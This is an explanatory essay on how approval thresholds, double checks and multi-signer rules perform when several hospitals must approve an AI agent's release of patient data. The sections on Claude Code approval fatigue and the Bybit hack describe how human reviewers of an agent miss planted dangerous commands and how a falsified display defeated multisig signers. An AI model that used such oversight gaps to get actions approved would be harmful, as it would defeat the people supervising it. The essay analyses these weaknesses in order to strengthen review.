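We assume that each director approves a good request with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. These figures are illustrative, and real reviewers may do much worse. We also assume that the directors judge independently, so once we know a request is bad, A's answer doesn't help us predict B's.

The chance that A, B, C and D approve a good request and E does not is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%. Any of the five could be the one who doesn't approve, so the chance of exactly four approvals is five times that, or 32.8%. The chance of five approvals is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. A four-of-five rule accepts either outcome and therefore passes 91.9% of good requests. In general, if each of n members approves with probability p, a rule that requires k approvals passes the request with probability

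Σ C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = k to m = n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m members out of n. The table uses p = 0.9 for good requests and p = 0.2 for bad ones.

| Rule | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 67.2% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 26.3% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.67% |
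| All five | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| Designated authority | 90.0% | 20.0% |

A majority blocks fewer good requests and passes fewer bad ones than a single director does, because it takes three mistakes to produce a wrong result. Unanimity stops nearly every bad request but also blocks about two in five good ones, because one director's mistake is enough to block a good request.

Reviews also take time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) weighs both kinds of error against the cost of evaluating projects, and points out that two organisations can accept the same projects at very different cost. Under "all", for example, the agent could ask the hospital directors one at a time and stop at the first refusal. The error rates would stay the same, but a bad request would need only 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ = 1.25 reviews on average, instead of five. A good request would need 4.1 reviews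 on average, but the answer could take much longer because the directors would review it one after another.

### Choosing the threshold from the cost of errors

The best value of k depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad request than to block a good one. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) models a set of projects in which a fraction α are good. A good project earns x₁ and a bad one loses x₂, so blocking a good project forgoes x₁.

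Let g be the probability that a director approves a good request and b the probability that she approves a bad one. If m of the n directors approve, the release is worth making when its expected gain is at least its expected loss:

α · gᵐ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵐ · x₁ ≥ (1 − α) · bᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ · x₂.

Dividing both sides by the terms for a bad request, and by α and x₁, gives

(g/b)ᵐ · ((1 − g)/(1 − b))ⁿ⁻ᵐ ≥ ((1 − α)/α) · (x₂/x₁).

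The left side measures how strongly the answers favour the request. With g = 0.9 and b = 0.2, each approval multiplies it by 4.5, and each refusal divides it by 8.

| Approvals out of five | Odds that the answers give in favour |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,845 to 1 |
| 4 | 51 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 1 |

If good and bad requests are equally common, the right side is x₂/x₁, the harm of a bad release divided by the harm of blocking a good one. When both errors are equally harmful, three approvals are enough, because 1.4 is greater than 1. When a bad release is 10 times as harmful, the hospitals should require four approvals, and when it is 100 times as harmful, they should require all five. Above 1,845 times, they should refuse even a request that all five approve.

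The wrong threshold can lead to large losses. If half of 1,000 requests are good, and each blocked good request counts as a loss of 1 and each released bad request as a loss of 10, the expected loss is about 74 under four of five, 206 under "all" and 294 under a majority. Most of the loss under "all" comes from blocking roughly 205 good requests, while most of the loss under a majority comes from releasing 29 bad ones.

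The right threshold depends on the share of requests that are good as much as on the harm from each kind of error. If nine in ten requests are good, the right side of the inequality falls to a ninth of the ratio of the two harms. The hospitals then need four approvals instead of five when a bad release does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good request. If only one in ten is good, they need all five even when a bad release does 10 times as much harm. The hospitals may therefore need a stricter rule for requests from strangers than for those from a university they have worked with for years.

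The example so far has assumed that all five directors are equally good judges. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences and the advisers' competence. It may be a simple majority, a weighted or qualified majority, or an "expert rule", under which one person decides.

Suppose both errors are equally bad, good and bad requests are equally common, and A judges either kind correctly 95% of the time. A's answer then carries odds of 19 to 1. If the other four are each right 60% of the time, each of their answers carries odds of 1.5 to 1, and all four together carry 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. That is never enough to outweigh A, so the hospitals would make the fewest errors by letting A decide alone. If the others are each right 70% of the time, their combined odds are about 30 to 1, and the best rule lets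 them overrule A when all four disagree with it. To apply either rule, the hospitals would have to know how good each director is, and A has a reason to overstate its record.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, is the best-known result about group judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters judge independently and all have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five people is right 68% of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

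When each director is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single director. Suppose a skilled forger sends requests that fool each hospital director 60% of the time. A majority of five would pass 68% of them, and a unanimity rule would pass 8%.

Independence is hard to secure, because even directors who vote in secret and never speak to one another can make the same mistake if they all read the same report on the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, which include shared evidence, shared methods, and even noise or heat that impairs everyone's judgement. Common causes usually lead people to be right or wrong on the same questions.

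Suppose that in 1% of bad requests, all five directors see the same false information and approve. In the other 99%, they judge independently as before. Unanimity then passes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 = 0.0103,

or about 1.03% of bad requests, instead of 0.03%. That is 32 times as many. The share under four of five rises from 0.67% to 1.67%, and under a majority from 5.8% to 6.7%. The shared mistake adds about one percentage point to each, but under unanimity it accounts for nearly all the bad releases. Adding five more hospitals that read the same false report would leave the figure at about 1%.

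This also changes the best threshold. If good and bad requests are equally common, five approvals now give odds of about 57 to 1 that a request is good, down from 1,845 to 1, because 59% of good requests and 1.03% of bad ones get all five. If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, even unanimous approval is no longer enough, and the hospitals would do less harm by refusing every request. A second source of information would help them more than a sixth signature. For instance, D could look up the company's owners in a public register instead of relying on the summary that the agent sent to everyone.

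A later version of the theorem, which the encyclopedia also describes, allows for misleading evidence. It assumes that voters' judgments are independent given their common causes, and that the evidence is at least as likely to help voters by any given amount as to mislead them by that amount. Majorities still become more reliable as the group grows, but they don't approach certainty. With very many voters, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

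Approvers may also copy one another. Suppose A answers first, and each of the other four copies A half the time and judges independently otherwise. Each director still approves 20% of bad requests, so her individual record looks the same. But when A wrongly approves, each of the others approves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Unanimity then passes 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, of bad requests, and a majority passes 16.7%, which is close to the 20% that A would pass alone. Unanimity also passes more good requests, 73% instead of 59%. If the hospitals want five independent judgements, they should keep each answer hidden until everyone has given theirs.

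### When approvers vote against their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each director votes according to her own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that jurors who all want a correct verdict may have a reason not to vote this way when the verdict must be unanimous. As a result, a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

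In the hospital example, a release corresponds to a conviction and a bad request to an innocent defendant. Suppose D has found something suspicious about the company. Any refusal blocks the request, so D's answer matters only if the other four hospitals approve, and D may reason as if they have. If they approved on their own evidence, four favourable findings and one unfavourable finding give odds of 51 to 1 that the request is good. If a bad release is only ten times as harmful as blocking a good one, D should approve despite its suspicion.

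But the others can reason the same way, and if they do, their approvals are weaker evidence than D supposed. In the model's equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. A director with unfavourable evidence approves some of the time, just often enough to be indifferent between approving and refusing.

The effect is larger when evidence is weaker. Suppose each director's evidence is right 70% of the time, both errors are equally harmful, and good and bad requests are equally common. Under unanimity, a director with unfavourable evidence then approves 58% of the time in equilibrium.

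| Rule and behaviour | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, everyone follows her evidence | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| All, everyone follows her evidence | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| All, strategic voting | 51.2% | 17.8% |

With strategic voters, unanimity blocks good actions and passes bad ones more often than a majority rule does. Under a majority rule, a director's vote matters only when the other four split two against two. Their findings then cancel out, so she has no reason to ignore her own.

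Whether unanimity or majority rule passes fewer bad requests depends on the size of the group. With three voters and the same evidence, unanimity with strategic voting passes 14% of bad requests and majority rule passes 22%. As the group grows, the rate rises towards 23% under unanimity and falls towards zero under majority rule. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term Jury Paradox for the finding that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person never disappears, however large the jury.

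The problem arises when the hospitals require more approvals than the harm from errors justifies. If releasing bad data is 100 times as bad as blocking a good release, and the original figures of 0.9 and 0.2 still hold, D's odds of 51 to 1 are too low, so D should refuse even if everyone else approves. Unanimity is then the best threshold, and each director can follow her own evidence. If a bad release is only 10 times as bad, the best threshold is four of five, and a director working under "all" has a reason to compensate for the rule being too strict.

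#### Tests and replies

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and another held three red and seven blue. The experimenters chose a jar at random and privately showed each subject one ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, with one answer standing for conviction. The experimenters varied the group size (three or six), the votes needed for conviction (a majority or all), and whether the group held a straw poll first.

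With this evidence, the theory predicts that under unanimity, subjects whose ball suggests innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Without a straw poll, about a third of these subjects voted to convict in groups of three and about half in groups of six. This is strong evidence that people vote strategically, since anyone who followed the ball's signal would never vote to convict in this case.

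The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Groups that had to be unanimous wrongly convicted less often than majority-rule groups, contrary to the prediction. One reason may be that a modest difference in how individuals vote has a large effect when all six must agree. Six voters would convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time at the predicted 65%, but only 8% of the time at 50%. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that requiring unanimity leads to more wrong convictions in practice.

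Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* challenges Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic model, in which a single vote for innocence acquits the defendant and jurors don't talk before voting. Real juries deliberate, and many must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, so a split leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial. A juror's vote then also matters when all the others favour acquittal. If she votes to convict against her own evidence, she may turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial, so she has a reason to vote honestly. The hospitals could copy this by treating a split as a reason to investigate further and ask again, rather than as a final refusal.

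Discussion before the vote can remove the problem. If the five directors share everything they know and agree on how bad each error would be, they will reach the same conclusion, and the threshold hardly matters. But if A cares less about leaks than D does, A may keep quiet about a finding that would make D refuse. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen's later view that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

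Asking the hospitals in sequence may not help. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the theory's counterintuitive predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another.

Another objection is that people care about how they vote as well as about the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a large group, one vote rarely decides anything, so even a slight wish to be honest can outweigh strategy. This argument is weaker for five hospitals. Under "all" and with the original figures, the other four approve a good request 66% of the time, and D's answer then decides the outcome. Signed approvals may do more to keep directors honest. A director who approved against her own security officer's advice would have to explain her signature if the data leaked, and it would be a poor defence to say she assumed the others had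 checked.

### When the only problem is that people don't answer

If the directors never misjudge a request but sometimes fail to answer before the approval window closes, no bad request can pass. A good one passes if enough directors answer in time, so the same formula applies, with p now the probability that each director does so. If p is 0.9, the figures for good requests are the same as before.

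| Chance that each director answers | All | Four of five | Majority | Designated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% | 73.7% | 94.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 91.9% | 99.1% | 90% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

To pass 95% of good requests under unanimity, the hospitals need each director to answer about 99% of the time. Deputies can achieve this, because if a director and her deputy each independently answer 90% of the time, at least one of them answers 99% of the time. The gain is smaller if both are away on the same public holiday.

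Directors may both misjudge requests and fail to answer them. A director who answers 90% of the time, and approves 90% of the good requests they answer, approves only 81% of good requests overall. Unanimity then passes 35% of good requests, four of five passes 76% and a majority passes 95%. Missed answers also stop some bad requests by chance, reducing the share that a majority passes from 5.8% to 4.4%.

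Silence and refusal have the same effect on a count of approvals, but they are different evidence about whether a request is good. If four hospitals approve and the fifth refuses, the odds that the request is good are 51 to 1. If the fifth doesn't answer for reasons unrelated to the request, the odds are 4.5⁴, or about 410, to 1. When a bad release does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, release is justified only in the second case.

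Neither "all" nor four of five distinguishes a director who refuses from one who doesn't answer, but a rule that requires at least four approvals and no refusals does. With directors who judge well but answer only 90% of the time, it would pass 91.9% of good requests, compared with 59.0% under "all". However, it can also pass a request that a silent director would have refused. A company that knew D's director was the most sceptical of the five could exploit this by sending its request on the first day of her holiday.

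## Do several human approvers really check more than one?

A second approver reduces errors only if she examines the request herself. Every k of n rule assumes that approvers do this. Nursing is a good place to test that assumption, because many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers have measured how many errors get past these double checks.

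### Two nurses and one dose

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies: ten observational studies, two randomised trials on wards and one in a simulated setting. They rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one.

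In the favourable study, which observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a second check (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72).

In the good-quality trial, Douglass and colleagues gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. Of the 21 pairs who had to double-check, seven noticed a wrong dose and 14 missed it, while only two of the other 22 pairs noticed one. The difference is large, but with so few pairs it could be chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not they have to double-check.

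The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. The researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records. The error counts are high because they include departures from hospital procedure.

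| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where policy required the check, the second nurse made no detectable difference. The interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit, partly because nurses skipped or cut short only 231 of the 3,563 required checks, which left few doses for comparison. Checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

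### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her what to expect, for example by naming the drug and dose, which may lead her to see just that. The Sydney hospital's policy required independent checks and came with a flow chart explaining them. Of the 3,563 required checks, 36 were independent and 3,296 were primed.

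The study is therefore evidence about primed checks and can't show whether independent checks work. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, pairs who checked independently found both planted errors more often than pairs who primed each other, but the numbers were very small.

Priming can't be the whole explanation, though, because nurses also primed almost all of the optional checks, and those were associated with fewer errors. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion because she is unsure gets more attention from her colleague than one who needs a signature. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits this explanation. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

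The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are scarce but defended independent checks, provided hospitals use them judiciously. This is a fair objection to dropping the practice, since ten weak studies can't prove that it fails, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a second signature adds much.

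Later evidence is mixed and mostly observational. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, based on few omissions. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, none of them a randomised trial. Ten examined what affects whether nurses double-check, and four examined ways to make them do it more often. Interruptions, heavy workload and having no second nurse nearby made nurses less likely to follow the rule.

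By default, the agent would send the directors of all five hospitals a summary that might already describe the company as a reputable research firm, which would probably prime them to trust it.

### Three signatures and one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet, which pays out only after enough of its owners have signed. The transaction that took the money had valid signatures from three of six signers (Curvegrid, *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack*, 2025), which was the number the wallet required (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025).

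Bybit said its forensic review traced the attack to a Safe developer's stolen credentials. The attackers used these credentials to alter the web page where Safe's customers prepare and approve transactions, and did not steal the signers' keys. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. When a signer approved it, the altered code saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one to the signer's wallet to be signed. It then restored the original details and attached the new signature to them, so the next signer again saw an ordinary transfer. Rivas and colleagues partly infer from the code what appeared on the page, but their account matches that of Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports him as saying that all the signers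 saw the correct address.

They had in fact authorized a change to the wallet. A Safe wallet stores the address of the program that contains its rules, including the rule about signatures. The signed transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced that address with that of the attackers' program. The attackers could then empty the wallet without further signatures.

The signers had a second source of information in their hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing key and receive each transaction before signing it. But Safeheron, which sells competing security products, says that Zhou's device displayed only technical parameters. Rivas and colleagues show that there was little to notice. The operation type was 1 instead of 0, and the other differences were in long strings of characters. Bybit had also signed a legitimate transaction of type 1 in January.

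Safe's contract correctly counted three valid signatures. Requiring six would have helped only if one of the extra signers had compared the page with something the attackers didn't control. Approvers who all rely on the same display provide only one check against this kind of error, however large k is. The signers also hadn't consented to what they signed, because they had agreed to move some money, not to give up the wallet.

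Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes similar attacks on the crypto companies WazirX and Radiant Capital, which lost $230 million and $50 million. The hospitals would have the same weakness if all five directors read the requests on a page that A's server delivers.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Even an accurate display doesn't help an approver who has stopped reading it. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue. Claude Code, its programming agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file.

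Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the testing company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

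Anthropic ran this study in support of a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no work of their own at risk and might have been more careful with their own files. Neither fact seems enough to explain a miss rate of 86%. Anthropic gives no figures for how long the testers looked at each prompt.

All of these measurements concern one person approving alone. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, who surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, also deal with permissions that a single user sets. None of this work tested a group, but the testers' miss rate has a worrying implication for groups. Suppose five people each approve 86.4% of dangerous requests, independently of one another. The share that passes would then be:

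| Rule | After any number of prompts (13.6% caught) | After 50 or more prompts (5% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 86% | 95% |
| Majority of five | 98% | 99.9% |
| All five | 48% | 77% |

A majority vote does worse than a single approver here, as it does whenever approvers are wrong more often than right. Requiring unanimous approval helps, but five tired approvers still let through about three-quarters of the actions they should block.

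Hospital directors who decide on one release a month would probably do much better than testers on their fiftieth prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its prompts for single actions. This suggests people look harder at larger, less frequent questions, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

### When everyone relies on someone else

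Diffusion of responsibility means people feel less responsible for a result when others share the task. D's director may skim the licence because four colleagues will read it, and each colleague may reason the same way. Zhao and colleagues warn that a double check can shift responsibility between the two nurses and make each less attentive, especially when their roles are unclear. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists the same weakness, along with distraction and extra work. Rank can make the problem worse, because a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

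Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which can't show how much attention falls. We can still calculate how large a fall would cancel the benefit of extra approvers. Suppose a director who decides alone catches 80% of bad requests. Under unanimity, five directors who judge independently match her even if each catches only 28%, since 0.72⁵ is about 0.2. Under a majority rule, each of the five has to catch about 67% to match her. If sharing the decision lowers each director's detection rate from 80% to 60%, a majority of five approves 32% of bad requests, compared with 20% for the single director.

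Unanimity therefore tolerates many more lapses by directors than a majority does, as long as the lapses are independent. It may also make directors less careful, because each knows that any of the other four can stop a bad request.

### What might make reviews stronger

Bybit's signers lacked a display that the attackers couldn't alter. Rivas and colleagues say that hardware wallets able to show structured messages can protect signers even when an intruder fully controls their laptops. But the message format Safe used couldn't translate an instruction nested inside another into readable text. They suggest a simpler contract that allows only ordinary transfers, which a device could describe in words, and a separate service that checks each transaction against preset rules. Rivas and colleagues based these proposals on an analysis of one theft and did not test them against other designs.

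The hospitals' request is easier to display because it has only a few fields. Each hospital could use its own software to compute the action hash and show the recipient, the file and the licence terms. D's security officer should also open a copy of the file and check that its hash matches, because a correct description of "snapshot 0412" doesn't reveal whether the snapshot includes names.

Sending approvers fewer requests should reduce fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% over a session supports this. One option is to let software approve routine actions, though the best method is less clear. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, but nobody would review the 11% it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

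Another option is to require a second person only for the riskiest actions. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. The selective policy is unlikely to be the cause, because units with no double check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. Units with more errors may have adopted the policy in response, or units with the policy may report errors more readily.

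Recording how long each director had a request open would expose the worst cases, such as a forty-page licence approved four seconds after it appeared. None of the studies described here tested whether such records improve decisions. Time spent is weak evidence of scrutiny, since the Sydney nurses' required checks took several minutes each and still made no detectable difference. A director could also leave a request open without reading it. The hospitals would do better to ask questions about short reviews than to set a minimum time, because directors would learn to wait until it had passed.

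Hiding earlier votes prevents directors from copying one another. The comparison of independent and primed checks supports this only indirectly, because it concerns nurses and drug doses, and none of these studies varied whether approvers could see earlier votes. Secrecy does harm if B has discovered that the company sells patient lists and D never hears of it. The hospitals could ask each director to record a provisional answer with her reasons, then show everyone all the answers and ask for a final decision. This would keep the first judgements separate and still let the directors share what they know. It wouldn't suit a procedure in which one director must rely on another's completed inspection.

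Zhao and colleagues report that education combined with visual reminders, continuing feedback, and barcode systems that track checks all increased the share of double checks that nurses carried out. But few studies evaluated these measures, and many count a recorded second check as compliance, whether or not the second nurse thought about it.

The hospitals could also give each director something different to check. B might inspect the file, C the licence, and D the company's owners, so that none could assume someone else was doing her part. The decision rule would then have to require all three reports, because under a plain three-of-five rule, approvals from A, B and E would be enough even if nobody had checked the licence or the owners.

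The hospitals could test whether any of this works by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally sending their directors a planted bad request that the executor can't carry out. They would learn how many each director catches, which they can't learn from a log of approvals. They should send each request to all five directors at once, so they can also see how often the directors miss the same ones.

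## When may some principals decide for the others?

Careful review doesn't remove every disagreement. D's director may read the whole licence, find no fault with the company, and still not want her patients' records sold. If A, B, C and E all want the sale, the hospitals have to decide whether four of them may sell something that partly belongs to the fifth.

### The case for requiring everyone's consent

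The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known argument for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* applies the idea of external costs, which economists normally use for private behaviour, to majority voting. A factory whose smoke dirties its neighbours' laundry imposes an external cost on them, meaning a loss they can neither prevent nor claim compensation for. Buchanan and Tullock point out that a majority does the same to the people it outvotes. If every member has to agree, each can refuse any action that would make her worse off.

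The group can still take actions that don't benefit everyone directly, because those who gain can pay those who lose. Suppose the company offers $100,000 for the copy, and the hospitals plan to split the money equally. Preparing the records would cost A, B and C $25,000 each, and D and E $5,000 each. A, B and C would each lose $5,000 and refuse, although the sale would earn $15,000 more than it costs. If A, B and C instead receive $27,000 each, and D and E $9,500 each, all five gain and can approve.

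The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had applied this reasoning to taxes in 1896. According to *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the book, he suggested that a legislature that required near-unanimous votes might quickly approve many spending programmes that couldn't win even a majority with standard financing.

Buchanan and Tullock also use agreement as a test. If bargaining costs nothing and the winners still can't pay enough to get everyone's consent, the action isn't worth taking. The test is less convincing for patient data, because a payment can compensate D for its work and any risk to its reputation but doesn't reach the patients who would suffer from a leak.

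### Holdouts

Under unanimity, a deal needs every member's consent. Buchanan and Tullock observe that each member can therefore try to get the entire benefit for herself. In the sale above, the hospitals have $15,000 to share after costs. If each insists on a profit of at least $4,000, they need $20,000, and the sale fails even though all five could have gained. This holdout problem is milder under a four-of-five rule, because the others can proceed without any one hospital that asks for too much.

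A holdout is hard to distinguish from a sincere objector, since D may talk about privacy while waiting for a larger payment. The hospitals could ban payments for approval, which would remove the profit from holding out. But this would also rule out the payments that allowed all five to agree.

In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described a related problem, the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can veto the use of a resource that it is underused. His main example was Moscow after the fall of the Soviet Union, where shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks on the street. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, disputes that vetoes explain this. A kiosk needs less money than a shop, which matters when credit is scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime all gave traders reasons to stay small. The Moscow case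 is therefore weak evidence of how much damage vetoes do. The pool could still be underused if each hospital, a funder and an ethics committee all held a veto.

### Two costs and a threshold

Buchanan and Tullock choose a threshold k by adding two costs. The first is the external cost that a member expects from actions she opposes, which falls as k rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, including the value of deals that never happen. This cost rises with k, steeply near unanimity because of holdouts. The best rule for a member has the lowest total.

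Suppose the agent receives 32 requests a year, and each hospital favours half of them, independently of the other hospitals. E opposes 16. Under a majority rule, a request that E opposes passes if at least three of the other four hospitals approve, which has a probability of 5/16. E can therefore expect five unwanted releases a year. The table uses an assumed cost to E of $10,000 per unwanted release and invented decision costs.

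| Rule | Unwanted releases | Their cost to E | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 15 | $150,000 | $2,000 | $152,000 |
| Two of five | 11 | $110,000 | $5,000 | $115,000 |
| Majority of five | 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Four of five | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All five | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Four of five is best for E here. If an unwanted release cost E $1,000, perhaps because the company received only summary statistics, a majority would be best, with a total of $15,000. At $100,000, E should want unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock likewise recommend different rules for different kinds of decision, with near-unanimity for those that change people's property rights. Their example is zoning, where a board may need near-consensus among the neighbours before it allows a new use for a plot of land.

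The rule also affects whether E should join the pool. If staying out would cost E $50,000 a year in lost research, then on the table's figures E should join only under the four-of-five rule, because every other rule would cost it more than staying out.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone agrees on the rule itself. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on each action, because people choosing a rule don't yet know which side they will be on later. On their account, some members may decide for the others because the others agreed beforehand to let them, in exchange for decisions that take less time and effort. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats this reduction in time and effort as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

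Real members can often predict which side they will be on. D already knows that it has patients with a rare disease, so it may want unanimity for reasons that the other hospitals don't share. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups if one group clearly dominates when the members choose the rules.

### The case for a majority

Buchanan and Tullock write that 51 per cent doesn't seem much better than 49, and they ask defenders of majority rule to show that one of the two cost curves bends sharply at the midpoint. One reason to expect such a bend is that if half the hospitals or fewer can approve a request, separate groups can approve two incompatible requests, such as two exclusive licences, and the hospitals then have to sort out the conflict.

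The mathematician Kenneth May gave a different kind of argument in 1952. He proved that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions:

- every combination of votes produces a result, which may be a tie;
- it makes no difference who casts which vote (anonymity);
- if everyone switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality);
- if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

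To see why, suppose A and B approve, C and D refuse, and E abstains. If the four voters switched sides, there would still be two votes each way. Anonymity requires the same result, while neutrality requires the opposite one, so the result must be a tie. If E then approves, positive responsiveness requires the tie to break in favor of approval, which wins three votes to two.

A designated authority violates anonymity. A four-of-five threshold violates neutrality, because the action is refused whether the vote is three to two in favour or three to two against. May's majority rule counts only votes cast. Requiring a majority of the whole roster favours refusal whenever someone abstains, so that rule isn't fully neutral either.

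The theorem therefore supports majority rule only for people who accept neutrality, and the hospitals have a good reason to reject it. If they refuse a request by mistake, they can approve it next month, but they can't recall a copy they have sent.

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked in 1969 which rule would least often give a person a result she opposes. Unlike external costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, his count includes actions that she wanted and others blocked. With the same 32 requests, E can expect these results:

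| Rule | Passed against E's wishes | Blocked against E's wishes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Two of five | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Majority of five | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Four of five | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| All five | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Decisions go against E as often under unanimity as under a rule that lets any hospital act alone. Unanimity protects E from unwanted changes but also leaves E stuck with an unwanted status quo. Buchanan and Tullock would reply that the hospitals could bargain for a change that benefits all of them, but this depends on bargaining taking little time and effort.

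Rae's count gives both kinds of disappointment equal weight. With the numbers in the table, requiring four of five approvals is better than a majority once an unwanted release is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed one. Unanimity is best once an unwanted release is more than four times as bad. A ratio above four seems plausible for identifiable patient records.

The effect of unanimity also depends on what happens when the hospitals disagree. Suppose the agent already sends a weekly extract to a university, and the pooling agreement requires all five hospitals to approve any change. Hospital A can then keep the extract going even if the other four, whose patients' records are in it, want to stop it. If each extract needed new approval from all five, any one hospital could stop it.

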